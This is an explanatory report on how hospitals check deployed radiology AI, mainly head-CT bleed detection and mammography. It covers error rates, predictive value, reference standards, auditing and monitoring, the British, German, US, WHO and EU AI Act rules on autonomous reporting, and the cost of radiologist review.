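# Radiologist quality assurance of deployed AI: what the law requires, what it costs and how to aim it at likely errors

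## What radiology AI does and what it means to check it

Radiology AI is software that analyses medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, usually to find signs of disease. Most modern products use deep learning, in which a program learns from many example images which features go with a disease. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,039 radiology tools, nearly 80% of all the AI devices on its list. These tools make mistakes, and their accuracy can change after a hospital installs them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, therefore asked hospitals to keep measuring performance once a tool is in use.

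Quality assurance here means finding the AI's mistakes and acting on them. Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images, do much of this work because few other people can tell when the software is wrong.

### One head CT, from scanner to signed report

A patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall and may be bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage). The treating doctor orders a CT scan of the head and marks the request as urgent or routine. The scanner produces a stack of cross-sectional images and sends them to the hospital's image archive. The examination then joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. *Advanced machine learning in action*, an early study of AI for head CT, explains that the length of the wait depends heavily on the priority marked on the request. A radiologist reads the images and writes a report, or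 a trainee writes it and a senior radiologist corrects and signs it. The treating doctor acts on the signed report.

The AI receives its copy of the images before anyone opens the scan. At the Danish hospital studied in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026), 5 mm-thick slices went automatically to a product called RAPID ICH. The software sent any suspicious slices back to the archive labeled "suspected hemorrhage". If no slice came back, the scan counted as clear.

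Products differ in what they do with a finding. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks a region for the radiologist to judge. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) also grades how suspicious the region is. Triage software (CADt) moves the scan up the worklist. The American College of Radiology (ACR) lists these as separate device types in US regulation. RAPS's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, from a handbook for regulatory specialists, tells manufacturers to state that triage devices only flag and prioritise patients and do not detect or diagnose disease, which is a narrower purpose than users may assume. Some newer products draft part of the report. In autonomous reporting, the AI issues the result and no radiologist reads the examination. The Berlin company Vara has announced a European certification to do this for mammograms that its software classes as clearly normal.

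AI for head CT is mostly used for triage, and its benefit is uneven. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, which covered 8,723 scans, reports that radiologists opened flagged outpatient scans about ten hours sooner than unflagged ones, and flagged inpatient scans about 38 minutes sooner. For emergency patients the difference was 12.5 minutes, which could be due to chance. Emergency scans are already near the front of the queue, so flagging them can save little time. A later test on nearly 10,000 scans, described in Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, found no gain in accuracy or reporting time.

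### Missed findings and false alarms

An AI error is an output that the reference standard contradicts. The reference standard is the best available evidence of what the scan really showed, such as a biopsy, later imaging or the verdict of an expert panel.

When the AI misses a finding (a false negative), any harm is to the patient who was scanned. Delay matters because nearly half of deaths from intracranial haemorrhage occur in the first 24 hours, according to *Advanced machine learning in action*. If a triage tool misses a bleed, the scan keeps its usual place in the queue and a radiologist will probably still find the bleed, but later than if the tool had flagged it. If the AI reported scans autonomously, no radiologist would look at the scan.

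Misses cluster in particular kinds of scan. RAPID ICH missed eight bleeds in the Danish study, nearly all of them small (at most about 6 mm across). *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri et al., 2025) reports the same pattern in a far larger set of 48,208 head CTs. The product tested found 95.9% of bleeds over 10 mm but 75.2% of small ones. It did worst on chronic bleeds, finding 66.8% of them.

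A false alarm (a false positive) harms more people. The patient may undergo tests for a bleed that is not there, other patients wait while a normal scan is read first, and the radiologist has to rule the finding out. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) measured reading times in a service that reads scans remotely for US veterans' hospitals. Radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on a bleed-free scan that the AI had flagged, against 8 minutes 38 seconds on one that it had not. Some of the extra minute may be due to the scans themselves, since calcium deposits and traces of old surgery can slow a radiologist as well as mislead the software. Harmless features like these caused most of the 203 false alarms in Denmark, including 71 from thickened membranes around the brain and 58 from calcified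 tissue in the brain's fluid-filled chambers.

A developer can usually trade one kind of error for the other. The software computes a score for each scan and flags scans that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* found the same trade-off among three competing AI services. The one that caught the most bleeds also gave the most false alarms.

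### Why a good AI can give mostly false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the AI flags. Specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have a bleed. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged scans that contain a bleed. Radiologists notice PPV most in daily work, because a lower PPV means that more of the alerts interrupting them are false.

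Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. The table applies those two figures to 1,000 scans at three prevalences. The first, 52%, is typical of the test collections in some earlier studies of RAPID ICH. The other two are 7.5%, from the Danish emergency department, and 2.7%, from the veterans' service.

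| Per 1,000 scans | Prevalence 52% | Prevalence 7.5% | Prevalence 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 520 | 75 | 27 |
| – flagged | 491 | 71 | 26 |
| – missed | 29 | 4 | 1 |
| Scans without a bleed | 480 | 925 | 973 |
| – falsely flagged | 23 | 43 | 46 |
| – left unflagged | 457 | 882 | 927 |
| Positive predictive value | 96% | 62% | 36% |

The software is identical in all three columns. What changes is the supply of bleeds: as they become rarer, the correct flags dwindle while the false ones hold steady or creep up. In symbols,

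PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where the top line counts the correct flags and the bottom line counts all flags. With the pooled figures, false alarms outnumber real bleeds once prevalence falls below about 4.7%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is misleading when few scans show a bleed. The veterans' AI was right on 91.7% of scans. A program that called every scan clear would have missed every bleed but still been right on 97.3% of scans.

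The right-hand column also shows why misses are hard to find. The AI leaves about 928 scans unflagged, and one or two of those contain a bleed. Someone would have to reread roughly 600 unflagged scans, chosen at random, to find each missed bleed.

Products in routine use often do worse than the pooled figures. RAPID ICH had a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 74% in Denmark, though Antulov and colleagues tested a 2021 version that the manufacturer has since replaced. The veterans' AI had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%. Both had a PPV of about 21%, the Danish software because it raised too many false alarms and the veterans' AI because very few of the patients had bleeds. The product that Chavoshi and colleagues examined had a sensitivity of 81.5%, compared with the 93.6% on which the FDA had cleared it. Part of the gap arises because Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded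 studies of chronic bleeds and of scans taken after surgery, which hospitals cannot exclude in practice.

### The radiologist's report as a measure of truth

All of these percentages depend on knowing which scans contained a bleed. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for British hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, lists pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the preferred reference standard, and allows the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging where those are unavailable. Pathology results and final outcomes are usually unavailable. A patient with a normal head CT, for example, goes home without a biopsy or second scan to confirm the result. Every patient has a radiologist's report, at no extra cost, so most checking relies on it.

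Radiology reports also contain errors. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, the reports missed 10.9% of the bleeds and the AI missed 12.4%. With error rates that close, treating the report as the truth distorts the AI's score. A bleed that the AI flags but the radiologist misses counts as a false alarm, and a bleed that both miss counts as a correct result. A report written with the AI's output on the screen is even weaker evidence, because the output may have swayed the radiologist.

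Large studies have another possible source of error, because nobody can read tens of thousands of reports by hand. Chavoshi and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the diagnosis from each report, and it did well on a test set of 100. But scans without a bleed outnumbered those with one by about 14 to one. If GPT-4o had misread 1% of the reports on bleed-free scans, it would have added about 450 false bleeds to the total of 3,136, and nearly all of them would have been counted as misses by the radiology AI. The radiology AI's true sensitivity may therefore be somewhat higher than 81.5%.

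Better reference standards require more reading by radiologists. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) combined the report with a second radiologist's reading of the scan. In Denmark, two senior neuroradiologists labelled all 844 scans without seeing the AI's results. For 842 scans, they agreed on whether a bleed was present, but they agreed on the type of bleed in only 57 of 63 cases.

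### Reading, auditing and monitoring

People use the word "checking" for three different activities, and a hospital that does one of them may believe it has done the others.

Reading every case alongside the AI is ordinary clinical work. The radiologist looks at the images, sees the AI's output and writes the report. An AI error that the radiologist notices does that patient little harm, but unless somebody records the disagreement, a department can use a failing product for months without knowing how often it fails.

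An audit periodically compares the AI's outputs on past cases with a reference standard. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a worked example for pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung. In its simple form, staff collect every chest X-ray that the AI flagged over some period and check whether each flag was right. This gives the PPV but not the sensitivity, because it leaves out the cases the AI missed. The fuller form uses language software to search all the reports for pneumothorax, matches them with the AI's outputs, and sends disagreements to an expert radiologist. A hospital can also audit before launch in "shadow mode", when the AI runs but clinicians do not see its results, so their reports are independent of it. Audits in practice are simpler. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the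 United States and Europe and found that the most common method was to compare past AI results with reports by hand.

Automated monitoring runs continuously and needs little of a radiologist's time. Software tracks indicators such as the share of scans that the AI flags, its processing time and how often it disagrees with the reports. These can reveal drift, a change in the AI's performance over time. The college's guidance describes a mammography AI whose recall rate tripled after a routine upgrade to the imaging system. Because these indicators need no reference standard, they are cheap to track but ambiguous. A rise in flags may mean faulty software or a week with more head injuries, and somebody has to look at the scans to find out. A newer kind of monitoring is meant to judge each output as it arrives. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* argues for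 this approach on the ground that retrospective checks depend on laborious labelling by radiologists.

### What the manufacturer owes and what the hospital owes

In Great Britain the manufacturer has a legal duty of post-market surveillance, which means following how a device performs after sale. Under stronger rules that took effect on 16 June 2025, manufacturers must collect more data, report serious incidents faster and meet clearer obligations to reduce risks, according to *Medical devices*, a guidance page from the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The college's guidance gives the start date as 1 October 2024, but that is the date of a separate set of radiation rules.

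The hospital is responsible for local monitoring. Only the hospital can see how a product performs with its own scanners, patients and staff, though the manufacturer may know how it performs across many sites. The radiation rules of October 2024 require hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the version in use and the year it was installed. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to put a named person in charge, ask the supplier for its surveillance plan, and report adverse incidents to the MHRA whether or not the supplier does.

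The guidance divides monitoring into three Ps: "people" (whether staff use the AI as its maker intended), "process" (whether the AI receives every relevant scan and returns results promptly) and "product" (whether its findings are accurate). Accuracy studies cover only product. For example, the AI in the veterans' service returned an error message instead of a result on 3,383 of 61,704 scans (5.48%), and Del Gaizo and colleagues excluded those scans from the accuracy figures.

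A hypothetical case in the guidance shows how a patient can be harmed even when the product works as designed. A child with a brain bleed has a CT scan at a hospital whose triage AI handles only adults. The radiographer notices the bleed but assumes the AI will move the scan up the list. It does not, and the report comes several hours late. An audit of the AI's outputs would find nothing wrong, since the AI was never meant to assess the scan. The hospital keeps using the tool for adults and sends every child's head CT to the top of the list.

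The division of duties may soon change. A national commission that the regulator set up recommended continuous monitoring of medical AI for as long as it is in use, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also wants sales contracts to state which risk controls fall to the manufacturer and which to the hospital, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. When the commission published its report in September 2026, the government promised a formal response but set no date.

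## Establish whether the law requires a radiologist

A hospital must satisfy several sets of rules before it can let AI report a scan that no radiologist has read. The one manufacturers announce is device approval. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which allows it to be sold in the European Union as a medical device. ChestLink reports a chest X-ray by itself when it finds nothing abnormal, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. The CE mark doesn't determine who may interpret an X-ray in a given country, what a screening programme accepts as a reading, or what an insurer will pay for.

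| Rules | Question they settle | Who usually makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Device approval | May a company sell this software for this purpose? | Device regulators and the bodies that certify on their behalf |
| Radiation law | Who may interpret an image made with X-rays? | National governments |
| Medical licensing | Who may diagnose patients? | Governments and professional regulators |
| Screening-programme rules | How many people read each image, and may software replace one of them? | Health authorities and the programmes themselves |
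| Payment rules | Which readings earn a fee? | Insurers and health services |

A company can get device approval with its own evidence and on its own timetable, but only a government, a programme or an insurer can change the other rules. An autonomous product can therefore be on sale for years in a country where no hospital may use it autonomously. A hospital saves time by checking radiation law and programme rules first, because a prohibition in either one prevents autonomous use however good the product is.

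### Great Britain requires a trained person, who need not be a radiologist

X-rays, CT scans and mammograms in England, Wales and Scotland fall under *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, or IR(ME)R. Their main purpose is to protect patients from needless radiation, but regulation 12(9) also requires the employer, normally the hospital, to take steps to ensure that a clinical evaluation of each exposure is recorded. The only exception is for people exposed while comforting a patient, such as a parent holding a child still. Clinical evaluation means interpreting the information that an exposure produces, "including the outcome and implications".

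The bar on autonomous reporting follows from the law's definitions. Clinical evaluation is one of the "practical aspects" of an exposure, and these are tasks for an "operator". An operator is a person whom the employer has entitled to do the task, and must be adequately trained. Software is not a person in law, so it cannot be an operator, however accurate it is.

*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) widened the definition of "equipment" from 1 October 2024 to include software that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation". The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* concludes that hospitals may use such software to support clinical evaluation, but that it "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance does not cover Northern Ireland, which has its own regulations. It is also not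 binding, and only a court could give a definitive ruling.

Official NHS advice for England already reflected the government's interpretation in January 2023, when *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* told hospitals that AI may support human decisions but not replace them. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) likewise describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices, so a British hospital could buy ChestLink, but on this view a trained person would still have to interpret every X-ray that the software called normal.

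A radiologist who approved the software's normal results in bulk, without opening the images, would probably not comply with IR(ME)R, because the duty to evaluate applies to each exposure. But IR(ME)R sets no minimum time or method for an evaluation, and the guidance only recommends that it be accurate and timely, so a quick glance at each image might well comply.

The person who interprets the image does not have to be a radiologist, or even a doctor. Only a registered health professional may refer a patient for an X-ray or take responsibility for justifying the exposure, but the regulations set no such condition for interpreting the result. In practice, radiographers and other trained staff do this work as well as radiologists, according to the British Institute of Radiology's *Clinical Evaluation* (2025). The regulations also cover only ionising radiation, which MRI and ultrasound do not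 use. A hospital that wanted AI to report MRI scans without a person interpreting them would therefore not be barred by these regulations, though it would face other obstacles.

The 2024 change's second effect matters more for quality assurance. Assistive software now counts as equipment, so Regulation 15 applies to it. The hospital must test the software before first using it on patients, then test its performance at regular intervals and after any maintenance that could affect it. A software update would plausibly count as such maintenance. The hospital must also define acceptable performance and specify what staff will do if the software falls short, which can include taking it out of service. The guidance recommends that the hospital's own designated staff do the first round of testing, rather than the installer's engineers.

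British hospitals must therefore have someone interpret every image and, separately, have someone test the software. Reading every scan meets only the first duty, and no rule requires the reader to record disagreements with the AI. The law leaves each employer to decide how many cases to test, how to choose them and what error rate to tolerate.

### Germany makes both the radiologist and the software compulsory in lung screening

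Britain's regulations and Germany's rules on lung screening both implement the 2013 European directive on radiation safety, but they differ a good deal. The German environment ministry's (BMUV) *Ordinance on the Permissibility of Using Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2024) took effect on 1 July 2024. It allows CT screening for people aged 50 to 75 who have smoked heavily for at least 25 years, and prescribes who reads the scan, in what order, and with what help.

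A radiologist first reads the scan without software, then reads it again with software that detects nodules (small spots in the lung that may be early cancers), measures their volume and calculates how fast they are growing. If the radiologist concludes that the patient needs an early repeat scan or prompt diagnosis, a second radiologist from an institution specialising in lung cancer independently repeats both readings. The two then agree on a joint assessment.

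A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the software's output forms an opinion that the output cannot have influenced. This is the only rule described in this section that makes a human compare their own reading with the AI's on every case. But a second radiologist looks only when the first has found something, so the second reading guards mainly against false alarms. If the first radiologist and the software both miss a small cancer, nobody else sees the scan.

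The ordinance is equally strict about the readers. Each must be a specialist in radiology and must have read at least 200 chest CTs in the year before starting. A first reader must then read 100 screening scans in the first year and 200 in each later year, and a second reader twice as many. Anyone who falls short must stop screening until they have completed a course of practice cases. The record-keeping requirements are lighter. Practices must count the people they examine and the results that call for monitoring or diagnosis. The ordinance does not require anyone to count how often radiologists change their opinion after using the software, although every screening scan produces an opinion before and after, and comparing the two would be useful in an audit.

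Germany's breast screening rules are older and less clear about software. Christiane Kuhl, who directs radiology at Aachen University Hospital, told the trade news site AuntMinnieEurope that the national programme neither encourages AI for interpretation nor accepts it as a replacement for a radiologist's reading. Alexander Katalinic of the University of Lübeck said in the same article that the screening guidelines are more than 20 years old and do not prohibit additional examinations. Many radiologists therefore use AI as an addition, but they are not paid extra for it, which discourages even this assistive use. An amendment now being prepared would add AI to the guidelines and provide the basis for reimbursement.

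### The United States reserves mammograms for physicians, and the WHO lets software read for tuberculosis

The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms in the United States. Under the FDA's rules, that physician must hold a state medical licence and read at least 960 mammograms every two years, and the report must carry the physician's name. The FDA enforces these rules and also clears AI products for sale, but clearing a product could not remove the need for a physician, because the requirement is in the Act itself and only Congress could remove it.

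Where no such statute applies, device approval can be enough to let a product work without a clinician interpreting its results. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It is used in primary care, and no clinician interprets the result (The Next Web, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). Radiation law doesn't apply because a retinal photograph uses ordinary light, and the mammography Act doesn't cover it either. The difference in the United States between IDx-DR and an autonomous mammogram reader therefore depends partly on which examinations Congress has regulated, and is little evidence of which software is more accurate.

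The World Health Organization (WHO) went further in its 2021 tuberculosis screening guidelines, recommending that programmes may use software in place of human readers to interpret digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over in populations where it advises screening. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Programmes use the software only to select people for a laboratory test for the bacterium, and that test provides the diagnosis. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary sputum test, but a miss is more serious because the person may get no further test.

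A WHO recommendation does not override national law. If a country allows only doctors or other trained people to interpret X-rays, a tuberculosis programme there would need either a change in the law or one of those people to read the X-rays after the software.

### What Vara's certificate allows, and what the AI Act adds

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced its certification under the EU's medical device law to report clearly normal mammograms autonomously. At least one radiologist still reads all the remaining examinations. The certificate covers only organised population screening, so it excludes women who come to a clinic with a lump or other symptom.

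The certificate does not oblige any programme to accept such a report. Vara does not expect immediate adoption and acknowledges that some customers' screening guidelines do not yet permit autonomous use. According to Kuhl, the programme in Germany, Vara's home country, is among those that would not accept it.

Vara also presents its certified system as a way to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device is high-risk if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. Most diagnostic imaging software meets both conditions, including Vara's product, which is in the second-highest of the EU's device risk classes.

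These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note on the final text by the law firm Cuatrecasas, both give this date. It is easy to confuse with 2 December 2027, when the duties begin for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Vara's press release correctly refers to oversight that the Act "will require", but its blog post of the same day uses the present tense, an error that The Next Web pointed out.

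The blog post describes the requirement as "a human to stay on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises a system as it runs, without approving each result. The phrase does not appear in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision on human oversight, but it fairly describes the minimum. A manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and stop it. How much oversight is enough depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Act requires people to separately confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and normally two people must do so. The article does not require a radiologist to read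 every mammogram, so Vara is right on the main point.

Article 14 of the Act assigns oversight to "natural persons", so software can help the overseers but cannot replace them. Vara therefore claims too much in its press release when it credits its monitoring software, ATMON, with providing the human oversight that the Act will require. ATMON monitors the AI and returns a clinic to full human reading when performance drifts. Vara's other statements suggest that radiologists take back control when ATMON alerts them.

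The requirement that the overseer be able to disregard or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation" is harder to meet, because nobody can reverse a woman's result if nobody opens her mammogram. The article softens the duty with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", and a regulator might accept supervision of a whole clinic's results in place of supervision of each one. It might also want something stronger, such as a human reading of a sample. The technical standards that would fill in such details are not ready, which Taylor Wessing notes was one reason for the postponement. The question may no longer matter if device law is revised as the European Commission proposed in December 2025, since the AI Act would then apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

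The AI Act does not currently require a radiologist, but a European hospital that complies with it must still follow any national rule that requires one.

### Do the reasons for a human reader hold up?

The stated purpose of the British and German rules is radiation protection. A dose of radiation carries a small risk, which is worth taking only if the patient benefits, and an image that nobody interprets brings no benefit. This is a good argument for interpreting every image but a weak one for requiring a human to do it, because a patient whose cancer is found by software has also benefited from the exposure. The argument also can't justify human review of MRI scans, which radiation law doesn't cover, even though an AI that misses a tumour on an MRI scan does the same harm as one that misses it on a CT scan.

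Accountability is a better reason for the rule. IR(ME)R makes each operator responsible for the evaluations they carry out, and Germany can suspend a radiologist from lung screening for lack of practice. A patient harmed by an error can find out who read the scan and ask why it happened. But this reason holds only if the named person really examined the image. Kuhl calls searching for cancer through hundreds of mammograms "an inhuman task", since only five to seven women in every thousand screened have the disease. If the software has already marked nearly all of the images as normal, a tired reader may do little more than agree with it. The rule would then identify someone to blame without reliably ensuring that the images were checked.

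A person can be responsible for a scan without reading it. The Royal College of Radiologists lists some proposals under which the manufacturer would share liability with the hospital or the government, or bear all of it when its product works autonomously. Britain has adopted none of these. There is little case law on AI that fails in medical use, and Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group that gave evidence to the national commission thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. Until Parliament or the courts settle who is liable, a hospital that stopped using human readers would be taking on a risk of unknown size. That is a good reason for caution today, but new legislation could remove it even if the software didn't improve.

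At least in breast screening, the state of the evidence is the strongest reason to keep a human reader. Vara rests much of its case on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, against 5.7 without it. As The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested radiologists who read with AI support and chose when to use it. The study therefore did not measure what happens when no radiologist reads the images. Katalinic, PRAIM's principal investigator, told AuntMinnieEurope that leaving normal images unread could cut the workload by up to 57%, but that figure comes from simulations.

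Direct evidence will take a long time to gather because the errors that matter are rare. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, 600 of them have cancer, and the AI clears half of the mammograms, including 1% of those with cancer. The 50,000 unread mammograms would then include six cancers. A product that missed cancers at twice the rate would leave twelve, and it would take a very large study to tell the two products apart with confidence. Most of the missed cancers would be found only when a woman developed symptoms or attended her next screening.

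A law that forbids autonomous reporting because there is little evidence for it also makes that evidence harder to collect. Trials only partly solve this problem in Britain, because IR(ME)R applies to research as well as to ordinary care. The EDITH trial of AI in British breast screening aims to cut the number of radiologists who read each mammogram from two to one, which fits the existing rule because a human still reads each image. The national commission on AI in healthcare has proposed that the MHRA first authorise new AI under close supervision and tight limits, but this is still a form of device approval. Unless the government also amended the radiation rules, even a fully authorised product would need a human operator to interpret each X-ray.

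Supporters of a human requirement can also point to public opinion. In polling for the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology in some capacity, provided that clinicians had sufficient oversight of it. The commission, which heard from more than 12,000 people, found broad support on similar conditions. But "oversight" can mean reading every scan or supervising the system and auditing a sample, and the published figures do not show which meaning people had in mind. The Health Foundation, a research charity, explored the subject more closely in workshops with 78 members of the public, who made human oversight a critical condition but put accuracy first. If human oversight reduced accuracy, for instance because radiologists overruled correct AI findings, a legislator could not determine from this evidence which to prefer.

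Radiologists have an interest in rules that require radiologists, and the Royal College speaks for them, so there is reason to examine its arguments closely. But the profession is divided over the rule. Kuhl, a radiologist and the president-elect of the European Society of Breast Imaging, believes that autonomous AI should take over the interpretation of screening mammograms and that radiologists should see only the positive ones. The other side has interests too. Vara sells the product it praises, and Hologic, which makes mammography equipment, sponsored the article in which Kuhl and Katalinic gave their views. The lack of a trial in which some mammograms go unread by radiologists is a better basis for judging the rule than anyone's motives.

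Shortages are a more serious objection. British officials expect the country to be 40% short of consultant radiologists by 2028, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Assistive AI has done little to relieve the shortage so far. In the Royal College's survey of departments, 56% reported that AI had made no difference to their workload and 37% that it had increased it. As long as a person must read every examination, the software can reorder or speed up the work, but it cannot reduce the number of examinations people read. Britain's rule strains staffing less than one that requires radiologists, because hospitals can train radiographers to report. Germany's lung ordinance does not allow radiographers to do this.

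A shortage of radiologists delays results, but delay harms some patients more than others. Someone with a brain bleed needs a quick result, and triage software can already move that scan up the queue without reporting it. Autonomous reporting of normal scans would mainly help the patients behind them in the queue, who would wait less. Whether that gain outweighs the few extra missed abnormalities depends on how long the queue is and how radiologists would use the time saved. A department with a two-day backlog has much less to gain than one where scans wait for weeks.

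The objection is strongest where there is no radiologist. In a district without one, requiring a radiologist to read every chest X-ray means in practice that nobody reads them. Even a mediocre AI product may find people there with tuberculosis who would otherwise go untreated and infect others. Tuberculosis also suits software unusually well, because the task is to look for one disease and a laboratory test checks every positive result. The objection is weaker for European mammograms. Radiologists are available to read them, though not enough, and if the AI wrongly clears a mammogram, no later test will catch the mistake before the woman's next screening or her first symptoms.

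## Work out what routine review costs

British radiation law requires hospitals to test their AI regularly but lets them decide how many cases to check. The decision is largely about radiologists' time, and AI has so far freed little of it. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census, cited earlier, 56% of departments saw no change in workload and 37% saw an increase, so at most 7% saw a reduction. These figures don't separate the work of checking AI from its other effects on workload, but the college considers checking part of the problem because each new tool needs its own monitoring system, which busy clinicians have to run.

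### Why many departments do not check

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June 2024 and found that 10 were not monitoring their AI. This was mainly because many of their projects were still in early validation, so there was little routine use to monitor.

The most common complaint across the whole group was a lack of time and resources. One radiologist had done the work voluntarily, without pay or time set aside for it. Another said the supplier had not suggested a way to monitor the product or set up a channel for feedback. Others described a lack of training, or long negotiations over which patient data the hospital could share with the supplier.

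The interviewers had approached 36 radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it. Departments without such a radiologist probably check less. This is consistent with a larger 2022 survey, cited by Chow and colleagues, in which 58.4% of the 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

Hospitals can't count on manufacturers to monitor AI tools after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure covers all of healthcare, not just radiology, and a manufacturer may monitor a product without having included a plan.

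### What a radiologist's second look costs

In the US veterans' service described earlier, radiologists took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to read a head CT that the AI had not flagged. At that pace, rereading 10,000 scans would take about 1,440 hours, or 36 forty-hour weeks. A reviewer who only had to check for a bleed, without writing a report, might be faster.

Germany has a public price for a similar task, a second radiologist's reading of a lung cancer screening scan. Its statutory health insurers have paid for this screening since April 2026. *Übersicht der EBM-Leistungen zur Früherkennung von Lungenkrebs ab 1. April 2026*, from the Bavarian association of doctors who treat publicly insured patients (KVB), lists fees of €95.04 for the scan and first reading together and €49.56 for the second reading.

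The second fee, €49.56, is only a rough guide to the cost of checking AI, because it pays for the double reading and joint assessment that German rules require when the first radiologist has found something. Most scans in an ordinary audit would be normal and probably quicker to read. But the fee also leaves out the €11.98 that the first radiologist receives for arranging the second reading and sending the images. If the two radiologists hold a separate conference to settle a disagreement, each can claim another €13.89, according to *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung mit Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie bei starken Raucherinnen und Rauchern* (2026), a guide from the national association, KBV. A scan that needs this conference therefore costs €89.32 on top of the first reading.

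A radiologist's reading can cost far less elsewhere. Bashir, Kik and colleagues (2022), in *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies*, estimated from salaries in Pakistan that reading a chest X-ray for tuberculosis costs $0.93 in a mobile van and $0.70 in a clinic. Lower pay explains only part of the gap with Germany, since a chest X-ray is usually one image and a CT scan may contain hundreds.

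### Tuberculosis programmes that use a remote radiologist

Some tuberculosis programmes cut reading costs by sending only certain X-rays to an off-site radiologist. *Overview of Country Programs using Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Chest Radiographs* describes a programme in Bangladesh that sends the radiologist an X-ray only if the AI scored it above the threshold and the laboratory test then came back negative. In Nigeria, an off-site radiologist read the images that the AI had classified as abnormal.

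Both arrangements save a lot of reading, but neither can reveal tuberculosis that the AI missed, because the radiologist never sees the X-rays it cleared. In a South African study of 18,041 people, both the AI and an off-site radiologist interpreted the X-rays. If the radiologist saw an abnormality that had been missed in the field, staff tried to collect sputum for testing. This can catch misses, but it requires far more reading.

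The overview gives no prices, and the costing studies contain little about remote reading. Bashir and colleagues assume that a programme using AI would still need 5% of a junior radiologist's time for remote support. Using their figures for salary and patient numbers, that comes to about 2 cents per X-ray for a van that screens 120 people a day and 7 cents for a clinic that screens 40. Nobody measured the 5%, and in the clinics it was meant for difficult images rather than for finding AI errors. *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* (Garg, John and colleagues, 2025) itemises the costs of a Nigerian screening campaign, from motorbike hire to sputum containers, but has no line for a radiologist's reading.

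### The rest of the bill

A second opinion shows whether two readers disagree, but setting a reference standard to determine who was right may take a third reading or another test. At the veterans' service's pace, the two neuroradiologists who labelled the 844 Danish scans would have needed about 240 hours in total.

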